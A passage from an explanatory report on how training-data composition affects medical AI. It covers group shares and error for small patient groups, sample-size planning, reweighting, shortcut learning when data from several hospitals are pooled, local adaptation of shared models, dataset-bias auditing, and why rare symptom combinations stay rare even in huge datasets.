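| 3% (same as the population) | 0.0897 | 0.0596 | 0.0605 |
| 9% (lowest average) | 0.0742 | 0.0598 | 0.0602 |
| 50% | 0.0621 | 0.0621 | 0.0621 |

Tripling the small group's share removes a large part of its extra error and barely raises the error for other patients. The average error is nearly the same in all three rows, so a developer who looks only at the average would have little reason to prefer one mix over another.

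### Experiments that vary the mix

In the best-known medical experiment of this kind, Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays, varying women's share of the training images from 0% to 100%. Accuracy for the underrepresented sex was lower than with an equal split, even when that sex supplied 25% of the images.

Rolf and colleagues did the same with age in the skin data. They kept the training set at 4,092 images, varied the share from patients aged 55 and over from 0% to 100%, and repeated each run ten times. The overall error rose sharply when older patients supplied less than 20% of the images. It changed little between the extremes, although the error in each age group changed considerably, much as in the worked example.

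Researchers need enough patients from each group to try every mix, so these experiments require far more data than any single training set uses. A team with a small pilot dataset could instead fit the formula to the pilot and calculate the best mix for the full collection. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with online book reviews from two genres, using pilots of 5,000 reviews and choosing the mix to minimize error in the genre with the higher error. On average, the calculated mix gave that genre a lower error than equal shares or the natural proportions did, without raising the overall error.

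However, recommendations from single pilots varied widely. Over ten repetitions, the recommended share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% when the new dataset was as large as the pilot, and from almost zero to 82% when it was eight times as large. A hospital has only one pilot, so it should treat the result as a rough guide at best.

### Planning a dataset with its smallest groups in mind

Statisticians can also estimate how precise a model will be for each group before anyone trains it. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, do this for logistic regression, a standard formula for turning a patient's characteristics into a risk. The user chooses the main inputs, describes how they are distributed among patients, and assumes a plausible model. Software then calculates how uncertain each patient's predicted risk will be for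 a given number of training patients, *n*:

variance of the predicted log-odds = *v*/*n*

Logistic regression adds up its inputs on the log-odds scale, where a risk *r* becomes ln(*r*/(1 − *r*)). The number *v* depends on the patient's characteristics and is larger for patients unlike most of those in the data. If the estimated log-odds has a variance of 0.1 for a patient with a 20% predicted risk, the 95% interval for the risk runs from about 12% to 32%. With four times as many training patients, it narrows to about 15% to 25%.

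Riley and colleagues applied this to predicting sudden kidney injury in intensive care from nine inputs, such as age and blood pressure. Older sample-size rules, which aim for good performance on average, gave a minimum of 511 patients. At that size, the 95% intervals are 0.17 wide on average, and a typical patient with a 20% risk could get a prediction anywhere between 10% and 40%. With the 20,413 patients the team had, the average width falls to 0.027.

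A random sample of 511 of those patients would include about 370 White, 40 Black and 13 Asian patients. The injury occurred in 17% of patients, so about two of the 13 Asian patients would have it. Even the full dataset has only 508 Asian patients, of whom roughly 90 would have the injury if their rate is average.

If the model doesn't use ethnicity as an input, those small numbers make no difference to the intervals. At 511 patients, the average interval width is 0.17 for both White and Asian patients. Adding ethnicity raises the minimum sample size to 795 patients and makes precision very unequal between the groups. The table gives the expected results at 795 patients. A decision is wrong if the predicted risk falls on the wrong side of 10%, the level at which doctors might start closer monitoring.

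| Group | Patients out of 795 | Average interval width | Average chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | about 575 | 0.13 | 10% |
| Unknown | about 87 | 0.21 | 12% |
| Black | about 62 | 0.24 | 13% |
| Hispanic | about 28 | 0.29 | 16% |
| Other | about 23 | 0.32 | 19% |
| Asian | about 20 | 0.35 | 19% |
| Everyone | 795 | 0.17 | 11% |

The order follows the group sizes. Interval width is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*, so the dataset would have to be about seven times as large, in the same proportions, for estimates for Asian patients to be as precise as those for White patients are at 795. The problem doesn't show in the overall figure because most patients are White.

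Leaving ethnicity out of the model doesn't solve the problem. A model without it assumes that two patients with the same nine measurements have the same risk whatever their group. If that is false, leaving ethnicity out makes the predictions for the smaller group less variable but biased. The method can't detect this bias because it treats the assumed model as true. Rolf and colleagues found the opposite problem in their experiments, where errors in groups with a very small share of the data could grow more when the model had group membership as an input. Fitting a separate model for each group goes further in the same direction, and in preliminary tests by Chen and colleagues it raised the error in both groups.

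How many patients are enough also depends on the decision the model informs. For a model predicting foot ulcers in people with diabetes, the usual minimum was 453 patients, while keeping the uncertainty interval around everyone's predicted risk no wider than 0.1 would require 9,126. The larger number is needed because of people with a risk of about 49%. But if doctors offer preventive treatment to anyone above 6%, those people will be offered it with either dataset, and Riley and colleagues consider 453 patients adequate. At a threshold of 20%, they would want about 1,224.

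### Giving a small group more weight

When developers can't collect data from more patients, they often change the training instead. In *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues (2025) sort the methods by when they act. Some change the data, for example by balancing the groups or adding artificial images, others change the training itself, and others adjust the finished model's predictions.

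Reweighting, the simplest of these, multiplies each patient's loss by γ_g/α_g, where γ_g is again the group's share of the population and α_g is its share of the dataset. If a group makes up 3% of the population but 0.3% of a dataset of 10,000, its 30 patients each count ten times. On average this gives the right balance between groups. But the model still has only 30 patients to learn from, and anything unusual about them also counts ten times.

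Rolf and colleagues prove more generally that, unless the weights are already optimal, a different mix of patients with different weights estimates the same average loss with less random variation. Groups with high weights should get more patients and lower weights.

Their experiments support the theory. They compared ordinary training with reweighting and with a method that repeatedly focuses training on whichever group has the highest loss. Both helped most when a group had a very small share of the data, and on the image tasks the worst-group method reduced group errors more than reweighting did. The benefit shrank as the mix of groups improved, and it was smaller than that of a well-chosen mix. Reweighting had little effect on the census data and the online course records, and it made predictions worse for the book reviews.

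Newer methods have reportedly produced larger gains. Yesil Science's *New Algorithm Cuts Missed Diagnosis Gaps* (2026) describes a study by Yupeng Zhang, Adam Dunn, Usman Naseem and Jinman Kim, who trained models so that the certainty of their diagnoses was similar in all patient subgroups. On 10,015 images of skin lesions, the difference in sensitivity between groups fell from 50 to 26 percentage points, while the overall AUROC rose from 0.94 to 0.97. On 10,000 images of the retina, the gap in detecting glaucoma fell from 41 to 31 points, and the AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.72.

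Fairer results did not reduce accuracy in either test, which is evidence against the common assumption that they do. A gap of 26 points is still very large. The study groups patients by combinations of age, sex and race. A dataset of 10,000 images probably contains few cancers in some of these groups, so chance may account for part of the gap both before and after training.

Healthcare in Europe reports that a research team tested four AI models for cancer pathology on slides from 20 types of cancer. All four were less accurate for some patients, depending on race, gender and age. The team's method for correcting this, FAIR-Path, made the models fairer, apparently with little effort.

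Narrowing the gap in missed cases between patient groups can increase false alarms. AuntMinnieEurope raises this concern about a study of training methods meant to reduce differences in how well pneumonia is detected on X-rays of men and women. False alarms can lead to more scans, unnecessary antibiotics and hospital admissions. Half of the images in the study showed pneumonia, far more than in routine hospital screening, so its results give little idea of how many false alarms there would be for each true case in practice.

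### Gaps that group size does not explain

Many studies attribute any difference between groups to the number of patients each group has in the training data. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (Zheng, Khan and colleagues, 2025) is a good test of that explanation because its groups differ so much in size. The researchers trained a transformer on the diagnoses and prescriptions of American veterans, then tested it on a separate 987,693 patients, using AUROC for predicting the cancer within 12 months.

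| Group | Patients used to build the model | Of whom had the cancer | Cancer cases in the test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 119,061 | 11,479 | 839 | 0.901 |
| Black | 25,708 | 3,038 | 221 | 0.870 |
| Men | 182,774 | 17,621 | 1,255 | 0.892 |
| Women | 28,071 | 505 | 45 | 0.900 |

Zheng and colleagues argue that the model does better for White patients and for men because the database has more of them. The comparison by race fits this explanation, but the comparison by sex does not. The model learned from only 505 cases in women, a sixth as many as in Black patients, yet it ranked women at least as well as it ranked men.

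Age is one possible reason for the high score for women. Female veterans tend to be younger than male ones, and a model can easily rank many healthy young women below a few older women with cancer. If so, the score is weak evidence of how well the model distinguishes women with cancer from healthy women of the same age. The team also compared the cancer rate among the 1,000 people with the highest predicted risk to the rate expected from age and sex alone. By that measure the model did better for men than for women, and better for White than for Black patients.

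The AUROC figures are also less certain than they look. The published 95% interval for women is 0.883 to 0.913, but a standard approximation gives a margin of about 0.06 either way with only 45 cases. By the same approximation, the gap of 0.031 between White and Black patients is about equal to its margin of error.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on chest X-rays and their written reports. The model missed disease more often in women aged 18 to 40 than in women over 80. Yet the Boston data contain similar numbers of images from the two groups, 25,350 and 29,209. The model also missed disease more often in women than in men, although women supplied 48% of the images.

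In a Spanish collection with almost equal numbers of images from men and women, researchers examined 48 findings that the model detected reasonably well. The rate of missed cases differed between the sexes by more than five percentage points for 31 of these findings. The largest difference was 24 points, for multiple lung nodules, but only 102 images showed that finding. The rate differed by more than 20 points between patients under 40 and those over 80 for 45 of the 48 findings.

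A lack of young patients can't explain gaps between groups of similar size. Part of the age gap probably comes from the single alarm threshold, as in Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' study. On 666 X-rays from Stanford, the model was on average about as accurate as three radiologists, but its rates of missed disease differed more between groups than theirs did.

The researchers suspect that the model uses signs of a patient's age, sex or race as evidence about disease. To test whether it could, they selected 480 X-rays with equal numbers from each group and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal features. The classifier identified women with an AUROC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94, and Black patients with 0.78. Radiologists were fairly good at identifying sex, much worse at age, and hardly better than chance at race.

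Lab Manager describes work by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues on the same idea, which researchers call a demographic shortcut. A model that has learned that young people are usually healthy may give too little weight to a faint shadow on a young person's lung. However, a model that can recognise a group does not necessarily take this shortcut. Queiroz and colleagues add that differences can persist even in carefully balanced datasets, because some images are harder to read and labels are inconsistent.

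### Test sets with too few patients

These comparisons depend on having enough patients to measure the error in each group. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* (Drukker, Armato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models from a competition run by the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), an American image collection. The models scored lung damage from COVID-19 on a scale of 0 to 24, and the test set had X-rays from 814 patients. Two of the patients were American Indian or Alaska Native, and three were Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander. The team left both groups out of the comparison.

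If a model correctly flags both of two ill patients, its true sensitivity in the group could still be as low as 22%, and if it flags three out of three, as low as 37%. Estimates from groups of about 30 are not much more precise. The test set had 31 Asian patients, of whom about 11 would have moderate or severe disease if they matched the overall rate. One missed case among 11 would lower the group's sensitivity by nine percentage points, and the study counted any difference above ten points as bias.

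Whether a model performed evenly across groups also depended on the measure. The winning model agreed about equally well with the radiologists' scores in every group, but its sensitivity differed by more than ten points for three of the 12 groups compared. The runner-up's agreement differed significantly in one group, but none of its sensitivity gaps exceeded ten points. The two models' overall agreement scores were almost the same, at 0.884 and 0.874 out of 1.

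Testing many groups also produces false positives. Drukker and colleagues compared nine models' agreement with radiologists across 12 groups, and 15 of the 108 comparisons gave a statistically significant difference. About five would do so by chance if no model were biased, and the study did not correct for this because it was exploratory. However, some patterns are too regular to be chance. Eight of the nine models agreed less well with radiologists for patients aged 75 and over, and seven had lower sensitivity in Black patients.

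Detecting a moderate gap in sensitivity between groups takes far more patients than most test sets have. A test needs about 200 ill patients from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% sensitivity in one and 80% in the other, at the usual 5% significance level. If the disease affects 1% of people and the smaller group makes up 3% of the population, a random sample would have to include about 650,000 people to contain enough ill patients from that group. A test that selects patients by group and diagnosis needs only about 400 ill patients in total, plus enough healthy ones to measure false alarms.

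## When data from other hospitals or countries fails to help

Developers who run out of patients at one hospital often add data from others. The larger dataset can produce a worse model, because hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping. Rolf and colleagues' formula for dividing a dataset between groups does not account for this possibility.

### How a model learns the hospital instead of the disease

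A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Scanners, image settings and the markers staff place in the picture leave traces on an X-ray. If one hospital has many more ill patients than another, these traces predict illness, and a model can learn them.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai data. Many of the X-rays there came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and the team's software also labelled Mount Sinai reports as pneumonia more liberally.

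| | Mount Sinai | NIH | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays with pneumonia | 14,515 | 1,353 | 15,868 |
| X-rays without pneumonia | 27,881 | 110,767 | 138,648 |
| Share with pneumonia | 34.2% | 1.2% | 10.3% |

A rule that ignored the lungs and flagged every X-ray from Mount Sinai would catch 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia cases (a sensitivity of 91%) and correctly leave 110,767 of the 138,648 others unflagged (a specificity of 80%). The AUROC of a yes-or-no rule is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which here is about 0.86. Within either hospital, the rule would give every patient the same score, so its AUROC there would be 0.5.

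A real model combines traces of the hospital in the image with signs of disease. Suppose a faint shadow is three times as common in people with pneumonia as in people without it. At Mount Sinai's rate of pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 61% chance of having the disease. At the NIH's rate, the chance is 3.5%. Each figure is right for its own hospital, but at a third hospital the model's estimate will depend on which of the two hospitals' scanners the images resemble.

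Zech and colleagues' pooled model had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH combined. It scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH, compared with 0.802 and 0.750 for models trained on each hospital alone. Pooling therefore added almost nothing within either hospital, and the high overall score came largely from telling the hospitals apart. A separate network identified the correct hospital for more than 99.9% of their test X-rays. It used a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital.

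The team then built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
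| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more closely pneumonia was linked to the hospital in the training data, the better the model appeared to perform on X-rays from the same hospitals. But all four unbalanced training sets led to worse results on the Indiana data than the balanced one. The Indiana data had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, so each figure in the last column has a margin of error of almost 0.1.

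Shortcuts also exist within a single hospital. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell their images apart every time. Pneumonia was more common in portable X-rays from the wards (41%) than in those from the emergency department (33%).

### Tests on many hospitals

Zech and colleagues studied one pair of hospitals. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covered all six pairs of four public chest X-ray collections, with nine labels. For every combination, the researchers trained one network on a single collection and another on both collections in the pair, then tested each network on new images from both sources. They measured accuracy separately for ill and healthy patients at each hospital and took the lowest of the four figures, called worst-group accuracy.

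Adding the second collection lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases (43%). This is surprising because half of the test groups came from the added hospital, which should have favoured the larger dataset. When the number of training images was held constant, so that the second collection added variety but not size, accuracy fell in 51% of cases.

In 37 of the 47 cases, the changes in accuracy matched what would happen if the model used the hospital as a shortcut for the diagnosis. Accuracy rose for ill patients where the disease was common and for healthy patients where it was rare. It fell for everyone else, including ill patients at the hospital where the disease was rare, who are the seldom-observed patients a larger dataset is supposed to help.

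Adding a second collection nearly always helped with enlarged hearts but mostly did harm with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that pneumonia is harder to recognise, so a model gains more by relying on signs of which hospital an X-ray came from. Losses also tended to be larger when the disease was rarer in the added collection than in the original one. Some of that loss may come from the fixed alarm threshold instead of this shortcut, because training on X-rays from a hospital with little disease probably lowers all of a model's scores.

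One remedy is to discard healthy patients from the hospital with less disease until both hospitals have the same share of ill patients. This improved the pooled model in 45 of the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, but only 33 of those models then beat the one trained on a single hospital. Where pooling had helped, balancing made the result worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded images.

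Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested a common way of dealing with scarce cases, adding cases from other datasets. In a breast screening programme in Newfoundland, only 149 of 5,997 examinations were suspicious. The team added abnormal cases, but no healthy ones, from a Chinese collection and a collection of scanned film images.

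| Training data | AUROC in Newfoundland | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newfoundland only | 0.737 | 66% | 66% |
| Plus Chinese cases | 0.644 | 55% | 63% |
| Plus scanned film cases | 0.640 | 55% | 66% |
| Plus both | 0.620 | 53% | 66% |

All the borrowed images showed an abnormality, so any trace of another source perfectly predicted disease in training but was useless in Newfoundland. The same image features identified an image's source with an AUROC of 0.9998, even though the team had processed all the images identically. The design is close to a worst case, the team trained only the last layer of the network, and the test set had only about 30 suspicious examinations. Even so, borrowing cases without borrowing healthy patients from the same place looks like a bad idea.

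Pooling health records can also do harm, even though they carry no scanner marks. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) trained models to predict death using data from 12 American hospitals in a public intensive care database, with 1,500 patients from each hospital for training and 400 for testing. The effect of adding one hospital's data to another's ranged from a gain of 0.08 in AUROC to a small loss. At one hospital with a death rate of 1.9%, a model trained on another hospital's patients scored 0.06 higher than a model trained on the hospital's own patients. Its own 1,500 training patients would have included fewer than 30 deaths.

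Shen and colleagues looked for a way to choose data sources in advance. They trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart and used its average certainty to measure the distance between the hospitals. The certainty is about 0.5 for similar hospitals and close to 1 for very different ones. The greater this distance, the worse a model trained at one hospital tended to do at the other, although the correlation was modest (−0.30). Differences in age, sex and race did not significantly predict the drop in performance.

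At hospital 199, a model trained on the hospital's own patients had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised this to 0.855, and adding data from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. Adding a sample from all the other hospitals left it at 0.842. These differences are small for a test set with perhaps 20 to 40 deaths.

The results for patient groups were inconsistent. At hospital 199, adding data from the three closest hospitals raised the overall AUROC but lowered accuracy in the worst-served group from 75% to 50%. At hospital 443, the same method raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 58% to 83%. Shen and colleagues attribute the result at hospital 199 to small samples, so their experiment cannot show whether careful pooling helps small groups.

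### When another source is worth adding

These experiments suggest a rule: add a source if the gain from a larger dataset exceeds the loss from the difference between the populations. A simplified formula shows how it works. It adds a penalty to the learning curve:

error = *a* · *n*^(−*b*) + *c* + *s* · *d*

Here *s* is the share of the training data that comes from outside, and *d* is the extra error a model would have if trained only on outside patients. The table uses the earlier invented values (*a* = 1.59, *b* = 0.3, *c* = 0.05), with *d* = 0.05 and nine outside patients added for every local one.

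| Local patients | Error with local data only | Error with outside data added |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.250 | 0.195 |
| 10,000 | 0.150 | 0.145 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.120 |

Data from the same outside source helps the small hospital a lot but hinders the big one. In practice, *d* is unknown, differs between diseases and groups, and may not grow in proportion to *s*. A hospital can find out whether outside data helps by testing on its own patients.

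Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, found the same pattern in real data on 400,000 intensive care patients from nine databases in America, Europe and China. They asked how many local patients a hospital needs before outside data stop helping. A hospital with very few should use a model trained elsewhere unchanged, one with more should adjust that model using its own patients, and one with a great many should ignore the outside data and train its own model. For predicting a measure of kidney function at a Chinese children's hospital, a model trained on fewer than 100 local patients matched one trained on six large databases from other countries.

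Londschien and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate by Burger and others that four times as much outside data gives roughly the same gain as twice as much local data. Their own method penalises a model when its average error differs between databases. It usually improved results by 1% to 4%, with the largest gains at the hospitals least like the rest.

*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared data from a European university hospital with the Boston intensive care data and concluded that outside models or data are useful only when local data are scarce. Simple models also transferred more reliably than complex ones. In *Is Exchangeability better than I.I.D to handle Data Distribution Shifts* (2025), adding a similar source to a dataset for outlining structures in medical images improved the results, while adding a dissimilar one made them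 worse. *dashi* (2026), a software library for measuring differences between data sources, comes with the advice to check how much sources overlap before pooling them.

### The case for varied sources

Many researchers argue that a model trained on varied sources copes better with a new hospital because its training data doesn't all reflect one hospital's practices, and there is good evidence for this. Zech and colleagues' pooled model did better in Indiana (0.815) than the models trained on Mount Sinai (0.756) or the NIH (0.725) alone, though the small number of cases there makes the difference uncertain. In Compton and colleagues' experiments, adding a second collection raised worst-group accuracy in 61 of 108 cases. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) reports that a model pretrained on pooled intensive care data transferred well to a dataset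 left out of the pretraining.

Data from two or three sources may not be varied enough to help. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five networks to detect glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, in photographs of the eye. Networks trained on two collections and tested on a third had an average AUROC of 0.695, compared with 0.702 for networks trained on one. Randomly changing the colours and brightness of the training images raised the single-source average to 0.754. Each collection had only 485 to 705 images, so the experiment is a weak test of what large and varied datasets can do.

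Evidence that varied data helps is compatible with the evidence against pooling. Variety helps when each source contains both ill and healthy patients in similar proportions, and when there are enough sources for their peculiarities to cancel out. Otherwise, the model can learn to use the source as a shortcut.

### Performance away from the development site

Most hospitals that buy medical AI did not supply its training data. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of systems that regulators had approved or clinics were already using, with 209,772 patients in all. It compared the accuracy of AI and clinicians on the same cases.

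| Where the study took place | AI | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Same country or city as development | 82.9% | 77.3% |
| Elsewhere | 74.1% | 76.3% |

The AI's lead at home was statistically significant. The clinicians' lead elsewhere was not (P = 0.45), though a real difference may still exist there. The two rows cover different systems and diseases, so they are not evidence that any one system lost nine points of accuracy when used elsewhere. The literature search ended in January 2024, so newer systems are missing.

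Evidence from poorer countries is even more limited. No study came from a low-income country, and about eight came from lower-middle-income countries. In those studies, AI scored 76.7% and clinicians 82.2%, but there were too few studies to interpret the gap with any certainty.

In Rahman and colleagues' glaucoma experiment, the average AUROC fell from 0.913 on images from the same collection to 0.702 on images from other collections. With the original thresholds, specificity fell from 87% to 51% and sensitivity from 83% to 73%. Resetting the threshold using 10% of the new images raised specificity to 67% but cut sensitivity to 61%, so most of the loss came from less accurate ranking of the images, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

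Some outcomes depend on how a particular hospital works. *External evaluation of the Dynamic Criticality Index* tested models that predict whether a child in hospital will need intensive care. The models, trained on data from many institutions, did much worse at a single hospital, where models built by the same method on that hospital's own data did very well. Whether a child goes to intensive care depends partly on free beds, staffing and local rules, and data from other hospitals provide no information about those.

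### Adapting a shared model to local patients

A hospital can use other hospitals' data without mixing them into its own by taking a model pretrained elsewhere and continuing the training on its own patients' data. The Mayo Clinic improved an openly released model this way with only 30,000 local X-rays. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2024), in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, tried this with health records. They took a model pretrained on 2.57 million patients of Stanford Medicine in California to SickKids, a children's hospital in Toronto, and to the Boston hospital whose records make up MIMIC-IV. At each site they used local labels to fit a small classifier for eight outcomes, such as death in hospital, a long stay or low blood sugar.

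| Average AUROC over eight outcomes | SickKids | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees, local data only | 0.855 | 0.807 |
| Stanford model as released | 0.880 | 0.828 |
| Stanford model after further training on local records | 0.901 | 0.848 |

Only the model in the last row was significantly better than the trees. The adapted model matched the trees with 128 labelled patients per outcome, less than 1% of the labelled cases the trees had used. It also performed about as well as models pretrained from scratch at each hospital, while using only 10% of the local records at SickKids and 40% in Boston.

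The gain was largest for the rarest outcome, low blood sodium, which only 92 of the 37,960 SickKids patients developed. The adapted Stanford model predicted it with an AUROC of 0.957, compared with 0.783 for the trees, although the uncertainty range for the trees was very wide. Records of mostly unrelated patients in another country can therefore help predict an event that is rare locally. However, low sodium is a common laboratory finding in medicine generally, so this result provides little evidence about diseases that are rare everywhere.

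This approach probably avoids the shortcut problem because all the labels come from one hospital. Every patient's record then carries the same traces of that hospital, so the model cannot use them to tell the ill from the healthy. But adaptation has limits. The Stanford model had no codes for many local events, so it processed about half as many events at SickKids as a model built there. The local trees remained the best choice at both sites for predicting long stays, which depend on how a hospital runs.

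### Finding shortcuts before training

Researchers at Johns Hopkins and the US Food and Drug Administration have built a tool, G-AUDIT, that checks a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) gives the example of a dataset of skin photographs from a cancer clinic and a general clinic. The cancer clinic uses a different camera and often puts a ruler beside a growth to measure it, so a model can learn that rulers and a certain picture quality mean cancer. A photograph that someone later takes with a phone won't have the ruler or that picture quality.

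Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe how the tool scores each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, on two measures. Utility is how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis:

utility = *H*(diagnosis) − *H*(diagnosis, given the attribute)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss. In the table of Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays, the uncertainty about pneumonia is 0.48 bits. Knowing only which hospital an X-ray came from lowers it to 0.32 bits, a reduction of about a third. If pneumonia were equally common at both hospitals, the utility of the hospital would be zero.

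Detectability is how well a model can work out the attribute from the image or record itself. The team trains a separate model to predict the attribute and measures how closely its predictions match the truth. If the disease changes what the image looks like, they do this separately for ill and healthy patients, so that signs of the disease do not count. An attribute is a likely shortcut when both measures are high. These are some of the results for 25,331 photographs of skin growths that a model has to sort into malignant and benign:

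| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The team resized all the photographs to the same dimensions, yet a model could still infer the original size, probably from traces of the camera or clinic. To estimate the possible damage, they inserted an artificial mark as informative as the real attributes, then reversed its meaning in the test images, which lowered the AUROC by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since a real camera rarely indicates the opposite of what it did in training. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably found nearly invisible marks that the researchers had planted in medical images.

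The tool cannot determine whether an attribute is a legitimate clue. In records of 34,386 intensive care patients, treatment with dopamine was highly detectable. Doctors give dopamine to very ill patients, and an expert has to judge whether a model should rely on it. The tool also checks only recorded attributes, and it detects misleading patterns, not missing patients. Skin colour had a utility of zero, but a model trained on too few people with dark skin could still fail them. The tool also cannot assess very small groups separately. In the intensive care data, the team merged or dropped categories with fewer than 100 patients, such as Guatemalan and Honduran.

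## Why rare symptom combinations stay rare in very large datasets

Adding hospitals to a dataset increases the number of patients, but the number who share a particular set of symptoms, diseases or treatments can stay close to zero. A combination can be rare even when every item in it is common, because the number of possible combinations grows far faster than any dataset.

### Counting the combinations

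Suppose a record can contain any of 100 findings, such as a cough, a raised liver enzyme or a diagnosis of asthma. There are 161,700 possible sets of three findings (100 × 99 × 98 / 6) and 75,287,520 possible sets of five. If each finding affects 1% of people independently of the others, all three findings in a given set occur together in 0.01³ of people, or one in a million. The table applies this calculation to 118 million patients, the size of Comet's dataset.

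| Findings in the set | Possible sets | Expected patients with a given set | Of whom in a group that makes up 3% of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1,180,000 | 35,400 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 11,800 | 354 |
| 3 | 161,700 | 118 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3,921,225 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 75,287,520 | 0.01 | 0.0004 |

These counts include everyone who has the set, whatever else they have. Each extra finding divides the count by 100, so a dataset has to be 100 times larger to cover sets of four as well as it covers sets of three. Even in a dataset of the world's entire population, about 8 billion people, the expected number with a given set of five would be only 0.8.

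Patients with five findings are much easier to find than patients with any particular set of five. About 342,000 of the 118 million patients would have exactly five findings, and about 99% of those would each be the only patient in the data with their combination.

Small counts make risk estimates imprecise. Suppose 20% of the people with a given set of three findings go into hospital within a year. The 95% margin of error for an observed share *p* among *n* patients is about

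1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 118 patients, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so a typical estimate of 20% would have a range of 13% to 27%. That is precise enough for some decisions. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,540 patients with the same set of symptoms, and so a dataset of about 1.5 billion people.

With four patients, the observed share admitted to hospital can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If the true risk of admission is 20%, there is a 41% chance that none of the four is admitted, wrongly suggesting no risk. If one is admitted, the 95% confidence interval for the true risk runs from about 0.6% to 81%.

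### Findings that occur together

Real findings are not independent. Diabetes damages blood vessels, smoking causes several diseases, and most illnesses become more common with age. Researchers measure the effect with a ratio called lift:

lift = share of people with the whole combination / product of the shares with each item

A lift of 1 means the combination is as common as independence predicts. Schiltz (2022), in *Prevalence of multimorbidity combinations and their association with medical costs*, calculated lift for combinations of 20 chronic conditions in a survey of 89,947 American adults. The highest lift for a pair was 7.4, for cardiovascular disease with heart failure. The highest for three conditions was 11.4, for high blood pressure, cardiovascular disease and diabetes, and the highest for four was 38.6, for those three with high blood fats. In the example above, lifts this high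 would raise the expected number of patients from 118 to about 1,350 for three conditions, and from 1.2 to about 46 for four.

These are the most favourable cases, because Schiltz kept only combinations that at least a million American adults had. That left 74 of the 190 possible pairs, 115 of the 1,140 possible triples and 34 of the 4,845 possible sets of four. All of them had a lift above 1, as expected for combinations chosen for being common.

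Correlation also concentrates the extra cases in certain patients. Suppose 10% of the 118 million patients are frail and have a 5.5% chance of each finding, while the other 90% have a 0.5% chance of each. The overall rate of each finding is still 1%.

| Findings in the set | Expected patients if findings are independent | Expected patients if 10% are frail | Of whom not frail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11,800 | 38,350 | 2,655 |
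| 3 | 118 | 1,976 | 13 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 108 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 6 | 0.0003 |

Frailty makes a set of four symptoms about as common as a set of three would be under independence. But only 13 patients who are not frail have a given set of three, compared with 106 under independence. A model would learn about that set almost entirely from frail patients, so its predictions might not hold for anyone else.

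Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Multimorbidity Trajectories Across Three National Ageing Cohorts*, studied combinations of eight chronic conditions in surveys of older people in China, England and the United States. They compared the observed count of each combination with the count expected if the conditions were independent. The median ratio of observed to expected was 1.01, and the middle half of the ratios lay between 0.74 and 1.51, with some combinations much more common than chance would predict and others rarer. Eight conditions allow only 256 combinations, including having none, yet the Chinese survey of 17,142 people never contained more than about 200 of them at once.

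### Counts in real patients

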